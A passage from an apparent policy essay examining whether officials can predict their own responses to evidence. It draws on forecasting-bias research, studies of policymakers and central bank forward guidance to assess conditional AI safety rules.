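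Levine and colleagues' rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), includes a new experiment that is more informative than the argument over coding. One group read a summary of a news article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their predictions averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the full article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not reliably different from the prediction. Those who first answered two questions on matters such as the quality of the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

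People predicted their first reaction fairly well, but a third of that reaction was gone within minutes. Both sides of the dispute accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general state of mind later, and a policy that takes months to carry out depends on officials' state of mind then. An official who can sign an order during the briefing may act while she is as alarmed as she predicted, but one who needs a consultation, a legal review and a vote has to keep returning to the subject when she may be less alarmed.

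Strong feelings can come back when something reminds people of the event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, the participants' everyday moods were no different from before the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. If officials are similar, regular briefings on a dangerous model might do more to sustain a response than one frightening presentation.

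### Judging the future by today's preferences

An official has to predict what she will want as well as how she will feel. People tend to assume that their future preferences will be more like their current ones than they turn out to be. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) call this projection bias and argue that people usually know which way their preferences will change but underestimate by how much.

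Their model uses utility, a number for how much a person values something. Let u(c, s) be the utility of an outcome c to a person in state s, where a state might be hunger, fear or being used to a certain income. Suppose she is now in state s′ and wants to predict how much she will value c once she is in state s. Her prediction, ũ, is a mixture of the right answer and her present preference:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

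The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. At 0 she predicts her future preferences perfectly, and at 1 she expects them to be the same as today's. The model assumes she knows which state she will be in. For example, she knows she will be hungry but misjudges how much she will want food.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured something close to this with 200 employees in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack that would arrive in a week. The options were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch, when they were full, and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. Each person knew whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, meaning anything but fruit, as quoted by Loewenstein and colleagues.

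| | Will be hungry when the snack comes | Will be full when the snack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but not enough. Full people who expected to be hungry were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack than full people who expected to be full again. But if the 78 percent reflects what hungry people really want, and the 26 percent what full people want, then 78 percent of the full people choosing for their hungry selves should have picked an unhealthy snack, and only 56 percent did. Putting these percentages into the formula gives an α of about 0.4. For hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full, it gives about 0.3. Percentages of people are not utilities, so these values are only a rough guide to the size of the bias.

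### A rule written in calm times

Suppose an official is writing a rule that would take a model off the market if it crossed a threshold. Today, with no such model in sight, she values enforcing the rule at +10 compared with leaving the model on sale. When the threshold is crossed, millions of people will be using the model, its maker will be threatening to move abroad, and a rival country will be about to release its own. In that state she will value enforcement at −5, so she won't want to do it. With an α of 0.4, her prediction today is:

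0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10 = +1

She expects her enthusiasm to fall from 10 to 1, so she may well think she has been realistic about the pressure. But she still wrongly predicts that she will enforce the rule. In this example, she mispredicts her decision whenever α is above one-third.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the rule calls for a drastic step, such as an emergency shutdown of a data centre, and the pressure on her comes from public fear after an attack. She might value the shutdown at −10 in calm times and +5 after the attack. Her prediction would be −1, so she would expect to hold back but would act. Projection bias makes officials underestimate the effect of pressure, whether to act or to hold back. If most of the pressure in AI policy comes from companies and international competition, officials will promise more than they will do. After a frightening incident, they may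 do more than they had promised.

Experiments with coffee mugs suggest one reason why taking a model off the market may be harder than expected. People value an object more once they own it. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who had been given a mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The people without mugs, who were rewarded for accurate guesses, thought that owners would ask $4.39. In another study, people who imagined being given a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked once they had one. A legislator who writes a rule before anyone depends on a model may similarly underestimate how reluctant she and her voters will be to give it up.

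Weather affects purchases in much the same way. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimated that a 30°F (17°C) drop in temperature on the day a customer ordered a cold-weather item raised the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. Someone who orders a coat on a very cold day seems to overestimate how much she will want it later. A 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, describes evidence of the same tendency in larger purchases. Buyers are more likely to choose a convertible in warm or sunny weather, and they pay more for a house with a swimming pool when it is hot.

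These field studies are useful because the customers were spending their own money in ordinary life, although a 3.95 percent change in returns is not large. They also raise the opposite of the worry about the official who writes her rule in calm times. Like someone who buys a coat in a cold spell, a government that writes AI rules in the weeks after a disaster may adopt a stricter rule than it will want once the fear has passed, and then repeal it or stop enforcing it.

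### When people foresee the pressure and give in anyway

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance now took something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Projection bias can't explain all of this. Some people were hungry both times, so they could tell from their current appetite what they would want later. Of the 11 in that group who had chosen fruit, nine switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. The smokers know how strong the craving is because they feel it now, but they require their future selves to show self-control that they won't show today.

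The researchers explain the switch with a simple model in which people count immediate benefits in full and give any later benefit only half its value. Suppose a healthy choice is worth 25 now and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 now and 100 later. At the moment of eating, the unhealthy choice wins:

Healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

Unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

But when someone chooses well in advance, all the benefits lie in the future, so she halves them all. The healthy choice is then worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. Nothing about the snacks has changed, and she may have foreseen her hunger perfectly. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that today's best plan is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to act.

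A safeguard on a dangerous model is like the healthy snack, because its drawbacks are immediate and most of its benefits come later. A minister might therefore support a strict rule for next year while knowing that she would be tempted to waive it if she had to decide today. Asked privately, she might correctly forecast that she will give in. Her policy shouldn't then be read as a forecast, since she wrote it to influence a future self she doesn't trust. It may have little influence unless it makes changing her mind difficult.

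Still, the advance choice seems to have had some effect. People who were hungry when the snack came were equally likely to abandon fruit whether they had been full or hungry when they first chose. Because more of those who had been full had planned on fruit, more of them ended up eating it. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this only after looking at the results, so it is weak evidence. They also told people they could take whatever they liked, and pretended not to know what they had chosen before. An official who breaks a published commitment does so publicly, and wanting to avoid that embarrassment may make her more consistent than the office workers were.

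### Standing up to someone in the room

Some experiments have compared what people say they would do with what others in the same situation do. In Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), an experimenter asked students to write an enthusiastic statement to help recruit their friends for a study of sensory deprivation. He had told them that earlier volunteers had found the experience very distressing, but he wanted them to leave this out. The students could refuse, and could also report him anonymously to an ethics committee.

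Other students only read about the situation and predicted what they would do. Nearly two-thirds said they would report the experimenter, and very few thought they would comply by writing the statement. Of the students who met him, fewer than one in ten reported him and about three-quarters wrote the statement. No student both predicted and faced the choice, so the study does not measure any one person's error. But the gap is far too large to come from chance differences between two groups of similar students.

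The students who only read about the experimenter did not have to disappoint anyone in person. They had also been told, in effect, that the request was an ethical problem, while those who met him had to decide for themselves whether it was one as he waited. Saying that one would report misconduct carries no risk, and people like to think well of themselves. All of this would apply to an official answering a questionnaire about what she would do if a powerful company asked her to overlook a test result.

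The closest parallel in AI is probably the staff who run the tests, who might have to take a bad result to a manager hoping for a good one. They may sincerely expect to speak up and then go along with softer wording. Unlike the students, testers can have more than a few minutes to decide, colleagues to consult and a professional duty to report what they find, but they also risk their careers. The experiment therefore suggests that testers would overpredict their courage, but it is little guide to how much.

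Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009) had some people witness an actor make a racist remark about a Black man who had just left the room, and asked others to imagine the scene. Those who imagined it expected to be very upset and to reject the speaker as a partner for a later task. Those who witnessed it were much less upset, and were more willing to choose him than the other group had predicted.

Levine and colleagues calculated that people overestimated their distress by 2.15 standard deviations in one of these experiments, the largest overestimate in their review, and by 0.78 in the other. They classed both experiments as using a general question about feelings after a delay, a type of question they criticise, so some of the gap in distress may come from the wording. But the wording can't explain people's choice of partner, because that was something they did rather than a feeling they reported.

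This finding should worry people who write AI policies most. Many people expect to be outraged when someone does something unacceptable, and they rely on that outrage to make them act. If the moment feels ordinary, they may not act. An official could well learn of a dangerous capability from an undramatic paragraph in a long technical report. The analogy is limited, though, because a passing remark is over in seconds and requires an immediate reaction, while a regulator can reread the report the next day.

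### Choices that count in advance

Economists compare what people say in advance with what they do in another way, with more encouraging results. In one game, the first player proposes how to divide $10, and the second accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, both get nothing. In the direct version, the second player responds after seeing the offer. In the contingent version, she states beforehand whether she will accept each possible offer, much as officials would in a conditional policy, and the experimenter applies her answer to the offer that is made.

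Brandts and Charness (2011) reviewed 29 comparisons between choices people stated in advance and choices they made in response to a real event. Sixteen found no difference, nine found mixed results and four found a clear difference. Punishment was one of the areas where the results tended to differ. People punished less when they stated their choices in advance than when they responded to a real slight. This is consistent with projection bias, since a calm person underestimates how much she will want to retaliate.

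People did this much better in a game than when they imagined a racist remark or an unethical request. One explanation is that a player who says in advance that she would reject a low offer may lose money by it, so she has a reason to think carefully and no reason to flatter herself. The games are also simple, since the player knows every offer that could come, and a low offer looks the same on the page as it does when it arrives. She usually sits alone at a computer, where nobody tries to talk her out of her answer.

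An AI policy shares few of these advantages. The people writing it can't list every form that a dangerous capability might take, and the companies affected will argue about whether the condition has been met. Players in an economic game often need only decide how they feel about an offer, but an official must first work out what a test result means. Participants in Aina and colleagues' experiment with coloured balls misjudged imagined evidence, even though they also had money at stake.

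The contingent version of the game also binds players to their answers, even if they would have changed their minds on seeing the offer. Under most AI policies, someone has to make the decision again when the evidence arrives. The agreement between the two methods is therefore evidence that people's considered preferences can be fairly stable in simple cases, but not that an official will carry out an unenforced promise under pressure from a company's lawyers.

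## How do officials respond to evidence?

Most people in the experiments so far were students, office workers or online volunteers. Officials have more practice at reading evidence and are accountable for how they use it, so their reactions might be steadier and easier to predict. Researchers have rarely asked officials to forecast their own responses, but several teams have shown officials evidence and recorded how they interpreted it.

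### Good news counts for more

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville interviewed 400 people who work on programmes in developing countries. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or "policy practitioners", such as operational staff at the World Bank. Most had attended workshops that paired governments with researchers to design trials.

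Each participant considered a hypothetical programme, such as free school meals, in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled in school. She assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. An interviewer then showed her the results of two imaginary studies, one of which was two percentage points better or worse than her average guess, and she assigned probabilities again. Some participants also saw confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is. The researchers randomly assigned them narrow or wide intervals.

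From the answers, Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person moved towards the new results:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Someone with a k of 0 ignores the studies, and someone with a k of 1 adopts their result. Participants who got good news had a k about 0.17 higher than those who got bad news, and their odds of moving more than halfway to the result were about twice as high. The size of this bias is uncertain. Only 55 percent of k values fell between 0 and 1, where they should be, so many people may have struggled with the task or reasoned in some other way. Among values in that range, the gap was 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

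Participants also distinguished between wide and narrow confidence intervals less than probability theory requires. A wide interval should make a reader cautious, because chance could easily have pushed the result up or down. The evidence for this error is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

Vivalt and Coville estimated the combined effect of the two biases. After seeing six typical studies, a participant would believe that a programme raised enrolment by 4.5 points, while someone who started with the same beliefs and followed the rules of probability would believe it was 4.1. The participant would also be overconfident, with a 95 percent confidence range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

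Neither bias differed significantly between policymakers and researchers. The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the study included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference in bias. The typical policymaker reacted as if a result were half a point better than it was, compared with a quarter of a point for the whole sample. A separate sample of online workers also showed both biases.

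Good news about an aid programme is that it works, but for an AI model it is presumably that the model is harmless. An official with the same bias would therefore be too easily reassured by a mild test result and too slow to accept an alarming one. This is a guess, since an official who has warned about AI for years might welcome an alarming result as proof that she was right. The participants were also reacting to invented results, and Aina and colleagues' volunteers gave imagined evidence less weight than real evidence.

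In another part of the interview, 308 participants saw real results and divided a small budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers promised to carry out the choices of one participant, drawn at random. When the results for cash transfers were a point higher, participants gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the budget. When the confidence intervals were wide, they gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less and moved most of the difference into research. So participants did respond to uncertainty when they had money to spend. An official with a noisy capability test may likewise prefer to pay for another test. This is sensible if it is safe to wait, but it is also an easy way to put off a costly safeguard.

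### When the evidence takes sides

Development officials seldom have a political stake in a school-meals study. In November 2014, researchers in Denmark tested politicians on the divisive question of whether private companies should provide public services. They emailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 responded.

The councillors saw a small table of invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. The table did not show percentages, but the figures worked out to 84 percent satisfied with one school and 75 percent with the other. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private. A parallel experiment used road maintenance.

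About three-quarters of the councillors who saw the neutral labels picked the better performer, whatever their politics. Among those who saw the political labels, 84 to 98 percent chose correctly when the figures best suited their views, but only 38 to 61 percent did when the figures most contradicted them. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a bias of similar size.

In a third experiment, more evidence did not reduce the effect of the councillors' preferences on their answers. They compared a public and a private rehabilitation provider using figures for one, three or five types of injury, all of which favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors who most liked that conclusion and those who most disliked it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because the first group improved. When the public provider was better,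 the gap also grew, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Some councillors may have drawn on what they already knew about public and private services, which would be reasonable in ordinary life. But the researchers had told them to judge only by the figures, and prior knowledge doesn't easily explain why additional figures widened the gap. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, still expect politicians to accept evidence eventually, because few can stay credible while denying unambiguous facts for years. A policy on dangerous AI may require officials to accept evidence sooner than that.

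An official who forecasts her response to a future test result probably imagines the result without political associations. By the time the result arrives, the model may belong to a company her party has championed, or the safeguard may have become the other party's cause. She may then interpret the result less accurately than she expected.

### Politicians' decision habits

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel tasks that psychologists use to study errors in decision-making. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as other citizens. In one task, a vote on extending a small loan programme, politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue the programme because of money already spent on it.

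Politicians also had a stronger preference than citizens for whichever option was described as the existing policy. Belgium was an exception, with 64 percent of politicians and 65 percent of citizens choosing that option.

Sheffer and Loewen (2018) found in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* that 440 local politicians in the United States were willing to take different amounts of risk depending on whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. In tasks like this, people typically choose the safer option when they read how many lives each option would save, and the riskier one when they read how many people would die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

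These habits would tend to make an official less willing to restrict a model than she was when she wrote the rule. Once the model is on sale, the existing policy is to keep it on sale, and her government may have spent heavily on the data centres that run it. Projection bias would make it hard for her to foresee how much these facts will matter to her. But an outside forecaster who knows about these habits can allow for them, and might predict her decision better than she can.

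### From a finding to a decision

Officials can accept a finding and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate with residents. The cities had volunteered for the trials and the results came from their own residents, but they adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases.

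Stronger evidence did little to raise this rate. According to the breakdown Collins quotes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 25 percent of the changes that had seemed to make things worse, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 percent of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose from 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent for the third with the largest. The difference is only about five trials, so it may be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out that cities paid some attention to the size of the effect.

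Cities were more likely to adopt a change if the trial had altered a communication they already sent than if it had created a new one, and this was the best predictor of adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues saw the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of new letters doesn't seem to explain it. They concluded that the main obstacle was probably organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter every year can easily switch to an improved version, but someone has to decide to send a new letter.

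DellaVigna and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners to predict what would determine adoption. Both groups overestimated how much the cities' choices would depend on the evidence. They were forecasting other people's decisions rather than their own, but this is still one of the few direct tests of whether people who work with governments can predict how governments will respond to a result. Their error should worry anyone who relies on a conditional policy, because such a policy works only if governments act on the evidence.

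The stakes were low, however, because a city that forgets to reuse a better letter puts nobody in danger. A model that could break into a power grid would get far more attention from senior people. It would also attract far more opposition.

Some officials do act on research. Vivalt and Coville describe a 2021 study in which Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research on letters reminding residents to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. The information influenced what the mayors did. In a second experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn research results. Other researchers have had some success improving how policymakers interpret evidence by training them in statistics or getting them to deliberate together.

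The mayors' response shows that officials do not ignore all evidence, and it also fits the American results fairly well. Mayors who had a template had little left to organise, and the letters were likely to bring in revenue. Some AI safeguards may also take little organising, such as an additional test in a review that an agency already conducts. An order to withdraw a popular model is unlikely to be as easy to carry out, especially if the government must first create an office to enforce it.

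### What officials say about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent.

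There was no statistically significant change in the officials' more detailed views, either about the effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050, such as on jobs or surveillance, or about any specific policy. But the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Each official saw only some of the detailed questions, so the surveys could have missed modest changes. Still, officials seem to have become more willing to regulate without greatly changing their minds about what AI would do.

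Officials who had tried to forecast this response could easily have been wrong. An official asked in 2022 what would make her support regulation might well have named a particular harm, when a popular product and a year of news coverage may have been enough. The two surveys sampled different people, so they don't measure how many individuals changed their minds or whether any of them would have predicted it.

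A local official who agrees that the government should regulate AI also commits to very little. Most of the officials surveyed thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel informed enough to make such decisions.

In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners, who are closer to the decisions that matter. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87 percent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and their own limit for it, 61 percent put the risk at or above that limit. That is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the full sample. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, which may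 have skewed the sample toward people already concerned about AI.

Even in this group, concern about AI did not always come with a preference for caution. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Yet only 32 percent of respondents favoured safety over speed in AI development, while 29 percent favoured speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. These answers can be consistent, since someone may fear losing control of AI but fear even more that China will develop it first. Stated concern is therefore not enough to forecast how someone will respond to evidence of danger.

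The respondents' answers about their institutions were more informative. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response and 48 percent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In written comments, they said there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. One said of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." If these practitioners are right, officials could notice a dangerous capability, believe the evidence and want to act, but still be unable to act in time.

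### Why institutions are harder to forecast

An official who can perfectly forecast her own response may still be wrong about what her government will do, partly because she may have left her post by then. Suppose three officials write a rule together, and each has an 80 percent chance of staying in her post in any given year. After three years, each has about a 51 percent chance of still being there. If their departures are unrelated, the chance that all three remain is about 13 percent, though an election could remove them all at once.

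A successor who inherits the rule may not know the reasons for it, and she never predicted that she would follow it. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. An early version of DellaVigna and colleagues' study of US cities listed the continued involvement of the staff member who had worked on the trial as one possible influence on adoption. The published version reports that key features of the cities did not strongly predict adoption, so turnover was probably not the main obstacle there. Turnover may matter more when the measure is controversial and needs an advocate.

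The need for agreement adds more uncertainty, because accurate forecasts of each official's decision are not enough to predict whether all of them will approve. If a restriction needs approval from a regulator, a security agency and a minister, each may correctly forecast an 80 percent chance of approving it. The chance that all three approve is then about 51 percent if their decisions are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), 80 percent if they always decide alike, and only 40 percent if no two of them ever refuse on the same occasion. If any one of the three could impose the restriction alone, the chance of a restriction would be at least 80 percent.

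Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often lack time to read research themselves and may rely on briefings from people like those in the study. Those people's biases can then affect a minister who never saw the original result. Suppose a minister and her adviser both think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a new test result should raise this to 60 percent. The adviser moves three-quarters of the way, to 50 percent, and reports that figure. The minister moves three-quarters of the way from her own view to the adviser's and ends up at about 43 percent. If she had promised to act at 50 percent, she would not act, even though both of them took the evidence seriously. Advisers can also exaggerate the evidence by dropping the caveats from a rough test, which may leave the minister more alarmed than the testers are.

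Institutions have routines, which can make them easier to predict than individuals. The best predictor of whether a US city would adopt a change to a letter was whether it already sent that letter, which could be checked without knowing what the staff believed. Similarly, someone who knows that an agency has no procedure for taking an AI model off the market may forecast the agency's response better than a minister who sincerely intends to remove the model.

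## Do central banks do what they said they would do?

Central banks have one of the longest records of officials forecasting their own decisions. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, raising it to slow inflation and lowering it to support jobs. Many banks also give forward guidance, which is a public statement about their future interest rates. The committee that gives the guidance also sets the rate, and it can change the rate on the day it votes, without a minister's approval or a new law. An AI regulator will rarely have this much control over its response.

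When a rate forecast misses, either the economy surprised the bank or the bank surprised itself. Suppose a committee follows a rule, f, that turns the state of the economy, x, into an interest rate. Then:

rate error = [f(actual x) − f(forecast x)] + [actual rate − f(actual x)]

The first bracket is the error about the economy, and the second is the error about the bank's own response. Committees rarely publish f, so outsiders have to estimate or assume it.

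### A promise that everyone expects the bank to break

Officials can break a promise without having misjudged anything. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon showed how in a 1983 model of time inconsistency. In a simple version, a central bank wants to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The first term is the harm done by inflation. The second is the benefit of inflation being higher than expected, since workers who agreed their wages expecting lower prices become cheaper to employ and firms hire more of them. b is how much the bank values those extra jobs.

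People set wages first, so the bank takes their expected inflation, πᵉ, as given. As inflation rises, harm grows at rate π and benefit at rate b, so the bank stops at π = b. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of b and are not surprised by it. The bank therefore gets no extra jobs and a loss of b²/2. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero.

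With b = 4, the bank ends up with 4 percent inflation and a loss of 8. It would do better to promise zero inflation and deliver it, but if people believed the promise, the bank could do better still by choosing 4 percent anyway, for a loss of 8 − 16 = −8. People therefore don't believe the promise.

An AI regulator could have the same problem. She wants companies to believe that she will block unsafe models, because then they will spend money on safety. Once a company has finished a model, her decision can't change how much the company spent on making it safe, and blocking a useful product may look worse to her than allowing it. Companies that expect her to allow it will spend less on safety from the start.

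In the model, the bank breaks its promise, but nobody makes a bad forecast. Anyone who knows b could have predicted the outcome, including the official who made the promise. An official can also sincerely expect to act but misjudge what she will want later, as the Amsterdam office workers did with their snacks. Nobody could have forecast that failure from her stated aims and known incentives. A penalty for breaking a promise helps against a known temptation, but it may do harm if the official was wrong about what the right response would be.

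### Guidance that predicts and guidance that binds

In January 2012, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least late 2014. Readers could take this as a forecast or a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) treated which it was as a question for outside researchers to answer from public information, although one of its authors regularly attended the Fed's meetings.

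"Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and the bank's likely actions. "Odyssean" guidance publicly commits the bank, as Odysseus committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast.

A central bank may want to commit itself in advance when its interest rate is near zero and it can't cut much further. It can promise to keep the rate low for longer than conditions will justify. If people believe the promise, they borrow and spend more now. When the recovery comes, that spending has already happened, and the bank is tempted to raise the rate earlier than it promised in order to restrain inflation. Campbell and colleagues point out that nothing forces a central bank to keep its promise, so it has to rely on its reputation.

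Only Delphic guidance is a response forecast, so it would be a mistake to score Odyssean guidance as one.

Outsiders could predict the Federal Reserve's interest rate quite well in ordinary times. Campbell and colleagues estimated a simple rule linking the rate to the economy for 1996 to 2007. The rate that forecasters and investors expected a year ahead typically differed from what the rule implied by only about 0.09 percentage points. But the rate was never stuck near zero in those years, so this result is a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast the response to something new.

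### Two unemployment thresholds

Charles Evans, one of the paper's authors and then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, had proposed in 2011 that the Federal Reserve keep its interest rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. The Federal Reserve adopted a version of this policy in December 2012, with an unemployment threshold of 6.5 percent.

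The Bank of England followed in August 2013. According to its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), the committee intended not to raise its rate from 0.5 percent "at least until" unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. The economics blog Mainly Macro's *The MPC’s Forward Guidance* (2013) noted two main differences from the American policy, the unemployment figure and an added exception for financial stability. The guidance had three escape clauses, which the Bank called "knockouts". It would lapse if inflation looked likely to be 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, if the public's expectations of inflation rose too far, or if low rates threatened the financial system.

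British unemployment was then 7.8 percent. Reaching the Bank's threshold would take about 750,000 new jobs, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. Employers added them far sooner than the Bank expected. In February 2014, with unemployment at 7.1 percent, the Bank replaced the threshold with a vaguer test of how much spare capacity the economy had. The Federal Reserve dropped its own unemployment threshold a month later. Unemployment fell below the former thresholds in both countries that spring.

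| | When the bank expected to reach the threshold | When unemployment reached it | First rate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England (7%) | Second half of 2016 | Early 2014 | November 2017 |
| Federal Reserve (6.5%) | Mid-2015 | April 2014 | December 2015 |

The banks' errors about the economy were large, more than two years in Britain and about one in the United States. Anyone who had expected a rate rise soon after the threshold made a second error in the opposite direction, because the Bank of England waited more than three and a half years and the Federal Reserve about 20 months. The two errors partly cancelled out. Someone who bet in 2013 on a British rate rise in late 2016 was about a year out. Someone who knew exactly when unemployment would reach 7 percent, and expected the Bank to act then, would have done much worse. (In between, the Bank even cut its rate, in August 2016, after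 the vote to leave the European Union.)

It is harder to tell whether the Bank had misjudged its own response. If its rule depended only on unemployment, it had. But the Bank also cared about pay and productivity, and both were weak. It had not foreseen that unemployment could fall so far without pushing up wages, which is an error about the economy rather than about its own response. This second explanation seems more plausible, since British inflation fell to about zero in 2015 and a rate rise would have been hard to justify. Both banks also waited longer than they had promised to, so neither gave in to the temptation that Campbell and colleagues described.

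A capability threshold has a similar weakness because it is only a proxy for the danger that officials care about. If a model crosses the threshold and nothing bad happens, officials may conclude that the threshold was wrong and that they needn't act. They could be right, as the Bank probably was, but an official who only wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can make the same argument.

### Thresholds and triggers

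Central bankers can defend this record by saying that they never meant the thresholds as triggers. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made this point when he announced the 6.5 percent threshold. The Bank of England (2013) likewise told the public that there was "no presumption" that breaching one of its escape clauses would lead to an immediate rate rise. The OBR (2013), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, accordingly described the Bank's policy as a promise not to *consider* raising the rate before unemployment reached 7 percent.

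The defence is correct about the wording, and neither bank broke its word. But it also means that the guidance was barely a forecast of how the banks would respond, because it ruled out one action before the threshold was reached and left everything afterwards open.

If-then commitments for AI work the opposite way, because they require a safeguard once a model crosses the threshold. A company that crossed its own threshold and then did nothing for three years couldn't use the central bankers' defence, unless it had only promised to consider acting. The two episodes are therefore weaker evidence about AI policy than they first appear, but they do show how easily the public reads a date or a number as a promise of action.

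### The rate forecasts of 2020 and 2021

During the pandemic, central banks cut their rates to near zero again and forecast that they would keep them there for years. Since 2012, Federal Reserve officials have published their individual rate forecasts four times a year as anonymous dots on a chart, the "dot plot". In March 2021, the median forecast for the end of 2023 was 0.1 percent. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, and by July 2023 the rate was between 5.25 and 5.5 percent.

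A rough calculation helps separate the two kinds of error. It assumes that the Federal Reserve raises its rate by 1.5 points for every point of unexpected inflation, as in the economist John Taylor's well-known rule. The table compares the median forecasts of March 2021 with what happened.

| | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast inflation | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Actual inflation (approximate) | 5.5% | 5.7% |
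| Forecast rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rate under the rule, given actual inflation | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Actual rate | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Unexpected inflation more than explains the error in officials' interest rate forecasts for the end of 2022. The officials were wrong about the economy and then responded roughly as the rule would suggest, though somewhat less strongly.

Officials correctly forecast that the rate would be about 0.1 percent at the end of 2021. But inflation was more than twice what they had forecast, and under the rule they should have raised the rate to nearly 5 percent. A score based only on the rate would be perfect despite this departure from the rule.

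The rule exaggerates this gap because it ignores unemployment and the officials' belief that much of the inflation would soon pass. They had announced in September 2020 that they would wait for full employment before raising rates and let inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a while. So they had forecast some of the delay, but presumably few of them had inflation above 5 percent in mind when they agreed to that policy.

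### Australia's "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia went further and attached a date to its guidance. In March 2020 it said it would not raise its rate until it was confident that inflation would be sustainably between 2 and 3 percent. In November it said it expected this to take at least three years, and in February 2021 it changed the estimate to "2024 at the earliest". It raised the rate in May 2022.

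Many Australians thought the Reserve Bank of Australia had broken a promise. Its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* (November 2022) says that the guidance always depended on the economy. In May 2022 the board judged that the economy had met its conditions for raising rates, and it raised them at that meeting. By this account, the bank forecast its own response well, and almost all of its error was in forecasting the economy.

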